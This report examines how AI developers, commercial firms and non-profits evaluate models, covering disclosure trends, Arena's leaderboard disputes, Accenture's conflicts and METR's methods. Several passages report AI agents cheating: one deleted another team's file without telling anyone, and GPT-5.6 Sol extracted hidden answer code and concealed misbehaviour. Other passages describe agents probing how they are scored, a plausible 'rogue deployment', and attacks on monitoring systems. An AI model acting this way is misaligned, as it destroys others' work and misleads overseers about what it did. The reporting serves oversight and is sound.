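Toxic output is the one social impact that companies test for intensively. An academic interviewee who develops and runs evaluations said companies focus on it because it is already part of "the corporate risk management model", whereas bias and unequal performance are less closely tied to reputational risk. A screenshot of a chatbot using a racial slur can spread within hours, but someone has to run a few thousand comparisons to discover that a model gives slightly worse answers in Swahili.

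An interviewee at a for-profit startup offered the more technical explanation that sensitive content is easier to define and measure than other social impacts, at least once the tester has chosen a cultural background. Both explanations are plausible, and the interviews aren't enough to distinguish between them.

The interviews were also weakened by more than their small number, because the scripted question about barriers to reporting gave "time, legal risk, reputational/investor harm, resources" as examples. Interviewees who then mentioned reputation were partly repeating a suggestion. The remark about politics is harder to dismiss, since the script didn't mention politics.

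### Has reporting declined?

The decline Reuel and colleagues found in reporting on bias and environmental impact is uneven. The table shows yearly averages for release reports on the same scale of 0 to 3, calculated from their quarterly averages and weighted by the number of releases.

| Year | Releases | All seven categories | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
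| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The environmental scores fell furthest. Most of the drop had happened by the third quarter of 2023, although the researchers date it to after that quarter. The average fell from 1.43 in the last quarter of 2022 to 0.75 in the next quarter and 0.50 by the third quarter of 2023. It then stayed roughly level until the end of 2024 and fell again in 2025.

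In the third quarter of 2025, the most recent, the overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66, its highest since early 2024. The average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, while the average for environmental costs fell to 0.18. That quarter had only 11 releases, so the rise may not last, but the data don't show a steady decline on every measure.

The timing also doesn't fit the political explanation well. The average for bias fell from 0.87 to 0.23 between the second and third quarters of 2024, more than a year before the interviews. It had recovered by the time the interviewee spoke of downplaying bias in the "current" climate.

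Part of the decline may come from a change in which companies release models. Meta's releases score far higher on environmental costs than Alibaba's, which average 0.1. If Alibaba releases more models and Meta fewer, the overall average falls even if neither company changes its practices. The number of releases more than quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, so the mix of companies could have changed a lot.

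Comparing each company with its own past avoids the problem. Meta reported in detail on bias for its earlier models OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the data. Reuel and colleagues saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. These comparisons are the best evidence that reporting on bias really declined at some large developers, though each rests on a handful of releases.

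These scores don't support the same conclusion about environmental costs. Meta's eight releases earned 22 of a possible 24 points in that category, so each scored at least 1. Anthropic scored 0 on all nine of its releases, so it had nothing to cut. The industry average could have fallen as far as it did largely because companies that had never reported their emissions made up a growing share of releases.

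### What only a developer can report

What a developer leaves out matters most when outsiders can't test it themselves. This includes the sources of the training data, the working conditions of the people who labelled it, the energy used in training and its cost. If a company paid 2,000 people in three countries to screen violent text, outsiders couldn't find out those workers' wages by prompting the model.

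Outside estimates of a model's energy use depend on what its developer discloses, and developers have disclosed little about recent models. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the launch of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, lists the number of parameters (a measure of a model's size), the architecture, the training data and the training methods as undisclosed.

Developers sometimes lack the information to calculate their own emissions. The emissions from a given amount of electricity depend on where the data centre is, and one interviewee from a for-profit organisation said that some companies that rent out computing "will not tell you the zip code". The developer could still publish its energy use and let others estimate the emissions.

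### Missing methods or deliberate silence?

Reuel and colleagues attribute the gaps on privacy and moderation labour to a lack of reliable methods. They argue that developers choose not to report environmental impact, because developers used to report it. This second explanation is convincing, since some developers published such figures as early as 2020 and the methods are still available.

The explanation for leaving out privacy is less convincing. Outsiders have reported on it in detail, with the 12 third-party items on Google's models averaging 2.7 out of 3. A common test checks whether a model will recite personal details memorised from its training data. The developer could run this test more easily than anyone else, since it has the training data to compare the answers with. Most release reports still omit privacy. Existing tests surely miss some leaks, but that is a reason to report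 the results with caveats rather than leave the subject out.

A developer hardly needs a scientific method to report on moderation labour. It could state how many people it hired, where, for what tasks and at what pay. If it used a contractor, it may not have these records, but it could require them in the contract. Neglect may partly explain why developers say little about this. One interviewee said that the subject gets little "evaluation or real discussion", although it deserves more.

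Bias is the area where evaluation methods are most plausibly lacking. Outsiders have published many bias evaluations, although the academic interviewee who spoke about toxicity said that none exist and called bias "very contextual". But a general-purpose model's score on a stereotype test is weak evidence of whether a hiring tool built on it will treat applicants fairly, and another interviewee described designing new frameworks as "incredibly time consuming". Missing methods can explain why developers don't report that kind of harm, but not why Meta stopped giving details of simpler tests that it had published for earlier models.

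System cards sometimes cover subjects that researchers are unsure how to measure. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 includes an assessment of the models' own welfare, which Mowshowitz (2026) discusses at the end of his commentary, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Researchers have no agreed way to measure an AI model's welfare, or even to establish that it has any, whereas electricity use is much easier to measure.

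Another reason, mentioned by one non-profit interviewee, is a lack of staff. This probably matters most for small organisations, but it doesn't explain the differences between companies very well. Cohere, a Canadian developer far smaller than Google or OpenAI, averaged 1.0 across the seven categories over six releases, compared with 0.74 for OpenAI and 0.32 for Mistral, another relatively small company.

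## What do firms that sell evaluations test, and for whom?

Commercial evaluators test what their customers will pay to know. The customer is often a developer that wants an outside opinion on a new model. It can also be a bank that wants to know whether a chatbot will give its clients bad advice. The bank has little reason to ask whether the same model could help someone design a virus.

The table lists the main ways of earning money from evaluation. Many firms combine several of them.

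| Business | Example | Main customer | What the customer wants to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for developers | Irregular, a security firm | Developers | How dangerous a new model is and whether its safeguards hold |
| Testing for companies that deploy AI | A service from Accenture that measures the gains from AI coding tools | Heads of technology at large companies | Whether a tool works for them and is worth its price |
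| Public leaderboard that sells services | Arena | Developers and large users of AI | Which answers people prefer |
| Expert-written test sets | micro1, which recruits professionals to write and judge tasks | Developers | Where the best models still fail |
| Consultancy as auditor | Accenture's work inside Anthropic | The developer | Whether its safety practices work, in a form that outsiders will believe |

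### Tests for developers and for companies that use AI

Irregular, whose clients include AI developers, tests how well models can hack. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of tests called FrontierCyber, the model gets a security objective but no planted weaknesses to find. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on between 14% and 17% at each level. Neither solved any of the "Elite" challenges. On a second set, which requires a complete multi-stage attack, GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

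These figures are probably more informative for OpenAI than the 100% on ExploitBench in its launch post. A test can't measure further improvement once a model gets everything right, but the next model could still score higher on the Elite challenges. The difficulty labels may not be entirely reliable, though, because GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones.

Companies that use AI mostly need to know whether a system works for their own staff and customers. Fathom, a non-profit that has talked to such companies, describes them in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* as working largely from scratch, without shared standards or independent verification. Many firms offer to help. The *AI Governance Vendor Report 2026* from IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, sorts their services into policy and compliance, technical assessment, auditing, and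 consulting. Many firms sell services in more than one category, so the firm that audits a company may also have advised it on its AI systems.

Sometimes the firm that sells the test also sells the product being tested. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a joint service to help chief information officers measure the value of AI in their engineering departments. The service combines a method for quantifying productivity gains and return on investment with staff training and redesigned workflows, all built around Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code (Anthropic, 2025). A customer who used the service to judge whether Claude Code is worth the money would be relying on a measurement from the company that makes the tool and a consultancy that helps install it.

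### Why expert-written tests wear out

Other firms supply the people who write the test questions. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, explain the demand for this work with a simple model of a benchmark score:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the true quality of the AI model and ξ is systematic bias, which can arise if the questions leaked into the model's training data. The last term is random error, ε, divided by the benchmark's validity, B, so halving the validity doubles this term.

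A question adds most to a benchmark when its difficulty is close to the level of the best models and it has not leaked. A question that every leading model answers correctly doesn't help to rank them, and neither does one that they all get wrong. As models improve, more questions become too easy and the benchmark needs harder ones. Few people can write those, so each new set costs more than the last.

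Esposito and Zhang use micro1's data on more than a thousand professionals to show that people with this kind of judgement are paid more. The argument is plausible, but micro1 recruits experts, so its business benefits if customers believe it.

The paper argues that private firms will still spend too little on the quality of their tests. Suppose that checking a benchmark's questions more carefully would cost $1 million and be worth $3 million to everyone who relies on the scores. If the firm can collect only a fifth of that value from its customers, it would take in $600,000 and lose $400,000 overall, so it won't do the checking. This conclusion depends on the firm collecting only part of the value, so it applies best to public benchmarks, whose scores anyone can read for free. A developer that commissions a private test set for its own engineers gets most of the benefit itself, so it has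 more reason to pay for good questions.

Publishing the questions would let outsiders check them, but the questions could then leak into training data. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the questions secret, publishing the procedure for writing them and putting an independent body in charge. Until such a body exists, buyers have to rely largely on the seller's reputation.

### Arena: from student project to company

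In 2023 students at the University of California, Berkeley launched Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. It turns the votes into a score for each model on a scale like the one used for chess players, where a model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests.

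Developers soon began quoting their Arena rank when they launched a model, which gave them a reason to optimize for the rank. In April 2025 Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, but the version that earned that rank was an experimental one tuned for conversation. When Arena tested the version that people could download, it ranked about thirtieth. Arena updated its policies and said that Meta had not met its expectations of developers.

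Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of about two million contests from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that Arena let a few developers test several unreleased versions of a model in private and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

They also found that developers had unequal access to data. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data from the site's contests and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A developer whose models appear more often sees more of the visitors' questions and learns more about which answers they like.

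To see how much this helps, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on Arena-Hard, a benchmark built from questions on the site. Without any Arena data, the model won 23.5% of its comparisons. When Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, the model won 49.9%, a relative gain of 112%. It did no better on MMLU, so it had probably learned what Arena's users like rather than become more capable in general. The gain on the live site might be smaller, because an AI model judges the answers on Arena-Hard, while people judge them on the site.

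The study has weaknesses. The researchers identified private versions partly by asking the anonymous models who had made them, and models sometimes get this wrong. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard.

Arena disputed some of the figures and denied being unfair. It had described its pre-release testing publicly since March 2024, and it argued that nobody was treated unfairly if one developer chose to submit more versions than another. It saw no point in publishing scores for models that the public couldn't use, but it agreed to change how it selects models for contests.

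Arena also argued that new votes after a model's release correct a lucky score. This solves one part of the problem. Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions and chance moves each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, but the excess will disappear as new votes come in. New votes don't solve the problem if some versions really do please voters more than others. The developer can then pick the version voters like most, and it will keep its lead however many people vote, even if it is no better at anything else.

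The project's founders set up a company in the spring of 2025 and raised $100 million in May, weeks after the study appeared. In September they launched a paid service that lets developers and other companies have the site's visitors evaluate models. The company raised another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and reported that customers were using the service at a rate of $30 million a year. It also shortened its name to Arena.

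The change from a research project to a company matters for the dispute over private testing. The students offered private testing as part of their research, and they mainly wanted to attract good models to the site. The company can charge developers for evaluations while also ranking their models in public. It has more money to fix problems such as uneven sampling, but it might now lose sales if a rule limited private testing.

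### Apollo Research's change of legal form

Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, meaning they secretly pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Until January 2026 it was a non-profit under a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that provides a legal home for other people's charitable projects. It then became a public benefit corporation. Apollo Research (2026) explained that demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a non-profit. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to help shape it.

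The new company raised money from investors led by the venture firm 50Y to build products. Philanthropic funding still pays for part of its research and its governance work. To avoid underpaying the non-profit for its intellectual property, the company had an outside firm value it and paid that amount.

Apollo also reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher. If the board grows to six, a second mission director will join. In either case, mission directors would need other directors' support to win a vote. Apollo said it was still working on other safeguards.

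By May 2026 Apollo was selling Watcher, which monitors AI coding agents for companies that use them. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), one part of Watcher blocks undesirable actions as they happen, and another lets security teams study past failures. Its customers want to know what the agents are doing on their systems, for example whether one has leaked a password or gone beyond its instructions.

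In the same update, Apollo ranks evaluations second in its research on scheming, behind the study of how scheming arises, because it says tests of current models can't predict how the next generation will behave. Apollo still runs evaluations with developers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI chose it in November 2026 as one of four outside assessors.

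Watcher gives Apollo a new commercial interest, because a finding that coding agents often misbehave is also a reason to buy a monitor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders need much deeper access to developers, on a web page with a banner that repeatedly invites readers to try Watcher. The argument may still be right. But an evaluator that sells protection can gain from making the danger look greater, whereas people who worry about paid evaluators usually expect them to be too lenient.

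### Accenture as Anthropic's evaluator

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic to red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations.

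Anthropic argues that Accenture will bring knowledge of how companies use AI. That is an advantage because specialists in biological weapons or AI scheming may miss a failure that appears only when an insurer connects a model to its claims system. But Accenture has this knowledge because it sells AI, including Anthropic's, to businesses.

The two companies already did a good deal of business together. Their December 2025 agreement created an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with its own staff and sales effort, and called for about 30,000 Accenture employees to be trained on Claude. Accenture also agreed to give Claude Code to tens of thousands of its developers, which Anthropic's chief executive called its largest deployment ever. Besides the service for measuring productivity, the companies planned joint products for banks, hospitals and governments. Accenture also advertises Cyber.AI,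 a cybersecurity platform it launched with Anthropic.

Accenture is Anthropic's customer, sales partner and evaluator. If Faculty's staff found a serious flaw in Claude, their colleagues at Accenture would have to explain it to clients they had advised to use Claude.

Whether this disqualifies Accenture depends on the definition of independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could argue that it doesn't depend on Anthropic financially. Even if all of Anthropic's $1 billion went to Accenture, that would be about $200 million a year, compared with Accenture's annual revenue of about $70 billion.

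The AI Evaluator Forum published a stricter rule on the same day as the partnership. Its open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which has more than 100 signatories, calls for embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the developer. Accenture seems unable to meet this condition while it runs a business group devoted to selling Claude.

Accenture also works with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. Accenture therefore depends less on Anthropic, since it can sell clients another company's model. But a partner of OpenAI will also have access to Anthropic comparable to an employee's, so the companies will need rules about who inside Accenture may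 see what.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly but would prefer pooled or government funding, which doesn't exist yet. Anthropic also works with METR and SecureBio, neither of which sells Claude to other companies. If either found a problem in an area that Accenture had examined and passed, readers would have some reason to doubt Accenture's work.

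### Gray Swan's ranking of its own market

On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched a public website that compares models on safety. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 17 benchmarks, including resistance to requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company's researchers write the tests, keep the questions private and publish the results.

The most widely reported test measures reward hacking, or getting credit for a task by cheating. It consists of 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One model deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

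| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest rates all come from OpenAI or Anthropic. The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance, but the order among the best models is less certain. If each scenario had only one variant, there would be 125 runs per model, and a rate of 0.8% would represent a single run. The actual number of runs is probably higher, but the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% could still come from very few runs.

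Gray Swan has business reasons to publish such a table. It advertises the company's skill to everyone who might need a security test, and a developer near the bottom has a reason to ask for help. The developers in the ranking are also the kind of company that hires security testers, and some have worked with Gray Swan before. OpenAI's card for o1, for example, included results from one of its red-teaming contests. Gray Swan continues to run these contests, and Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for the latest series. (Gray Swan calls its contest site Arena too, but it has no connection with the leaderboard company.)

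The tables also include one of Gray Swan's own products. On 2 December it added a result for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", a name it has used for models it modifies to resist attacks. The ordinary version had been the easiest of 24 models to break in Gray Swan's November contest. Both results may be accurate, but comparing the two versions calls for the same caution as a developer's report on its own model.

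None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured anyone. Google could be as valuable a client as OpenAI, yet Gray Swan published a rate of 62.8% for one of Google's models. But because the questions are secret, outsiders can't repeat the test to check that it is fair, and Google can't easily challenge it.

### Pleasing customers or keeping a reputation

How strongly a customer pushes for a favourable result depends on how it will use the result. A developer that hires hackers to find weaknesses before a launch wants them to find as many as possible, because criminals will look for them afterwards. The same developer may want a favourable result when it plans to show the report to regulators or include it in a system card.

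Even then it needs a tester that people trust. If an evaluator approved everything, its approval would soon persuade no one and would not be worth buying. Accenture has another reason to be careful, because its own clients use Claude and would blame Accenture for a danger it overlooked.

Reputation is a weaker safeguard than this suggests, because it works only if other people discover an evaluator's mistakes. Clients can keep many commercial tests confidential, and a weakness they miss may go unnoticed for years. Public criticism doesn't always hurt business either. Arena raised $100 million within weeks of the publication of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, and its valuation nearly tripled in the eight months after that. Its investors may have thought the criticism was wrong or the problems were easy to fix, but the episode gives little reason to think that unequal access hurts a leaderboard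 commercially.

A firm with few possible customers is also under more pressure to please them. One that tests chatbots for thousands of banks and retailers can lose a client without much harm, but a specialist in the most advanced models has perhaps half a dozen possible clients, each of which can hire someone else next time. Auditors in other industries have faced the same pressure. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would forbid any payment that depends on the findings and would give evaluators full editorial control. These rules would protect a report while it is being written, but the developer could still decline to renew the contract afterward.

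## What do non-profit model builders and non-profit evaluators test?

A non-profit doesn't have to recover the cost of a test from the people who use it. The firms that Esposito and Zhang describe would lose money by improving a public benchmark, but a charity can improve one if somebody donates the money or the work. Non-profits that train models have done this partly by building evaluation tools that anyone can run. Those that test other organisations' models have mostly studied a few severe risks.

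### Why open-model projects build evaluation tools

EleutherAI began in 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open alternative to GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers. To show how their models compared with others, they had to run the same benchmarks on all of them under the same conditions. They couldn't copy the scores other developers published, because a score depends on details such as the wording of the prompt and the number of worked examples in it.

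EleutherAI wrote the Language Model Evaluation Harness, free software that runs many benchmarks on different models. Someone who adds a benchmark writes a short file that specifies the questions, the prompt and the scoring rule. The harness then gives every model the same prompts and scores the answers by the same rule.

The scoring rule can change the result. On a multiple-choice question, the harness can compare the probabilities the model assigns to each answer and take the highest, or it can let the model write a reply and search it for a letter. A model that begins its reply with a long explanation might pass under the first rule and fail under the second. Because the file is public, readers can see which rule produced a score. This would help explain why different organisations report different scores for the same model.

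An open project needs a public evaluation harness, the software that runs the tests, so that outsiders who use its model can repeat its results. A company can manage with private software because its engineers can compare each new model with the last one. A harness doesn't fix a bad benchmark, and it works best for tests that a program can score.

### How the builders report on their own models

Reuel and colleagues scored the release reports of EleutherAI, Ai2 and BigScience, three well-known open projects. Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, publishes training data and code along with its models. BigScience was a temporary collaboration of about a thousand researchers that released the multilingual model BLOOM in 2022. The table compares the three projects with three companies on the study's scale of 0 to 3.

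| Builder | Releases | All seven categories | Bias | Sensitive content | Performance disparity | Environmental costs | Financial costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | 3 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| EleutherAI | 4 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Ai2 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 1.50 | 0.83 |
| Google | 15 | 1.30 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.67 |
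| Meta | 8 | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 11 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 1.36 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

The three open projects score well below Google and Meta overall and well above Mistral. Google's lead over them comes mainly from its scores on bias and sensitive content. EleutherAI and Ai2 score slightly higher than Google on environmental costs. EleutherAI scores zero for sensitive content on all four of its releases, although it maintains software that makes many such tests easier to run.

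Two of the study's co-authors are from EleutherAI, and Reuel and colleagues disclose that some of the team worked on models in the sample. The team applied the same procedure to every model, and EleutherAI's middling score shows no sign of favouritism.

The non-profit averages depend on whether BigScience counts as a non-profit. The researchers classify it as academic, but it could also count as a non-profit builder because it was a collective that trained its own models. Moving its three releases into the non-profit group raises that group's overall average from 0.56 to about 0.62. Its average for performance disparity, the category where non-profits looked weakest, rises from 0.25 to about 0.67, almost the same as industry's 0.70.

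### Mission, resources or a habit of openness?

An interviewee at a for-profit startup suggested that non-profits "have less resources, hence they do not evaluate that widely". A non-profit interviewee also mentioned a lack of staff, but worked at an organisation that develops evaluations, so neither remark comes from a non-profit model builder explaining its own choices about what to test.

A non-profit interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that organisations can't solve many of these problems in house and need "agreement on standards". A common standard would especially help small builders, because a team of ten may have nobody who can design a privacy test but could run an existing one and fill in a template. The interviewee thought better reporting would take legislation, presumably because no single organisation can make the others adopt a standard.

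Staff shortages would explain part of the pattern. An open project that publishes its training recipe already has a record of which chips it used and for how long, so it can report its environmental impact and financial costs with little extra work. A new bias test takes far more time. But Mistral has much more money than EleutherAI and reports less in most categories, so resources can't be the whole explanation.

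Reuel and colleagues suggest another possible reason: a non-profit's mission may drive its fuller reporting on environmental impact. They call the low scores on performance disparity unexpected. Two companies in the same data also provide evidence for a simpler explanation.

Stability AI and Hugging Face are for-profit companies that released all their models in the sample with open weights. Like Ai2, both score higher on environmental and financial costs than on performance disparity, where Stability AI averages 0.25 and Hugging Face 0. Publishing how a model was made may therefore matter more than whether the builder is a non-profit, although these samples are also small.

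Open weights also let outsiders run tests the builder skipped. For EleutherAI's models, the study includes 18 third-party items on sensitive content, with an average score of 2.7, and eight on privacy, all scoring 3. A small project could reasonably leave these tests to others.

### How evaluators choose their questions

Non-profit evaluators usually start with a harm they want to prevent and design tests around it. METR, for example, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. For that to happen, an agent would have to be capable of acting alone for a long time, inclined to do something nobody intended, and able to avoid detection. METR studies each of these conditions, as well as how much AI speeds up AI research, because rapid progress could leave people little time to react.

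SecureBio is concerned about pandemics, so it tests whether a model would help someone obtain or make a dangerous pathogen. For example, it tested whether GPT-6.2 Astra would help people evade biosecurity screening. Testing the model's legal reasoning would not address that concern, even if the results were useful to a law firm.

Transluce has a broader aim, which its *Independence and Transparency Policy* describes as producing tools for overseeing AI and applying them to topics of public interest. One of these tools, Docent, helps people analyse what AI agents did during a task. An organisation that starts from a method can apply it to many harms, and Transluce's work covers both agents' behaviour and risks to users' mental health.

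An evaluator's mission also affects which models it tests. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve involved a partnership with the developer, either OpenAI or Anthropic. For the other three, METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba without the companies' involvement. METR would learn little about loss of control from testing a less capable model from a small developer, even if millions of people used it.

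METR's published conclusions don't show an obvious bias towards finding danger, although people who join an organisation because they fear a particular danger might be too quick to find it. In June 2026, METR (2026) judged that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. These cases suggest that METR can reach reassuring conclusions, even though its mission clearly influences what it studies.

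### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. The figure describes the difficulty of the task, so the AI agent may finish much faster or run for longer.

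METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score, pays skilled professionals to attempt them, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has to use an estimate instead.

Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools, and adjusts the set-up using a small group of practice tasks. The model then makes six attempts at each task in a separate, larger set. Programs and people look for signs of cheating, and several reviewers check the suspicious attempts. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

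Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here, t is the time a human expert needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

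The curve does not show how much results vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. The human experts had no prior knowledge of the project, so METR compares them to a new employee or a freelancer rather than someone who knows the code well.

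The measure has become less useful as models have improved. When METR (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks in January 2026, only 31 took eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Cheating makes the problem worse. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats such attempts.

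| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It judged the model partly by other benchmark scores from OpenAI and by the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

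### From testing models to examining companies

METR now relies more on information from developers. For its September 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) mainly used information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and supplemented it with ten working days of its own tests. The developer's information gives METR a broader view than its tests alone could, but errors or omissions in that information are more likely to affect its conclusion.

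Evaluators would still need inside information even if they had better tests. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents. METR might worry more about a later model that seemed to misbehave much less, because the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. To tell whether such a model is safer or more deceptive, an evaluator needs to know how the developer trained and monitored it.

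METR also reviews developers' safety arguments. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about its use of models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. METR's November review of a later report was more favourable, although METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That review drew on extensive private data, whereas *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report.

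METR also tests the systems that are supposed to catch misbehaving agents. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026. Another employee later did similar work at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities.

METR gained access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the main conclusion, which is that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. No developer could have produced this comparison alone, because developers don't have access to their competitors' internal models.

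Investigating the Hugging Face break-in was different work because the evaluators had to establish what had already happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's premises. Two of them worked for METR and the third was Redwood's chief scientist. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). The investigators concluded that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring their evaluation. They couldn't have reached that conclusion from benchmark scores or public information.

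METR described its early work on GPT-4 and Claude as "informal pilots of what an audit might involve" or research collaborations, and said that it had not audited either model. It had signed confidentiality agreements, and nobody formally expected its findings to affect the models' release. It tested early versions of GPT-4 but could not train them further, and it never had access to the final version. Its priority was to develop methods that governments, companies or other evaluators could use.

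METR has more access now, but in June 2026 it still warned readers not to treat its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. Readers who find METR's name in a system card should therefore check what it tested and concluded, rather than assume it approved the release.

### Extreme risks and everyday harms

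Critics of this agenda argue that it focuses too much on disasters that may never happen and too little on harms people already experience. The subjects are narrow. METR's *Updates* page lists 35 items from June 2023 to November 2026, and no headline mentions bias, energy use or the people who label training data.

METR explains its priorities in its mission statement by arguing that people could lose control of AI without intending to, and that events might move too fast for them to respond once the danger became obvious. On this view, evaluators have to look for the danger before it causes visible harm. By contrast, a developer can correct a biased chatbot after people complain.

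Victims of everyday harms often don't know about them, which weakens that contrast. A job applicant may never learn that a model ranked her below an equally qualified man. Someone has to test systematically to find the pattern, just as they would to find out whether an agent can evade monitoring. The better argument for METR's priorities is that some mistakes would be irreversible. The strength of this argument depends on how likely such mistakes are, which evaluators have not settled.

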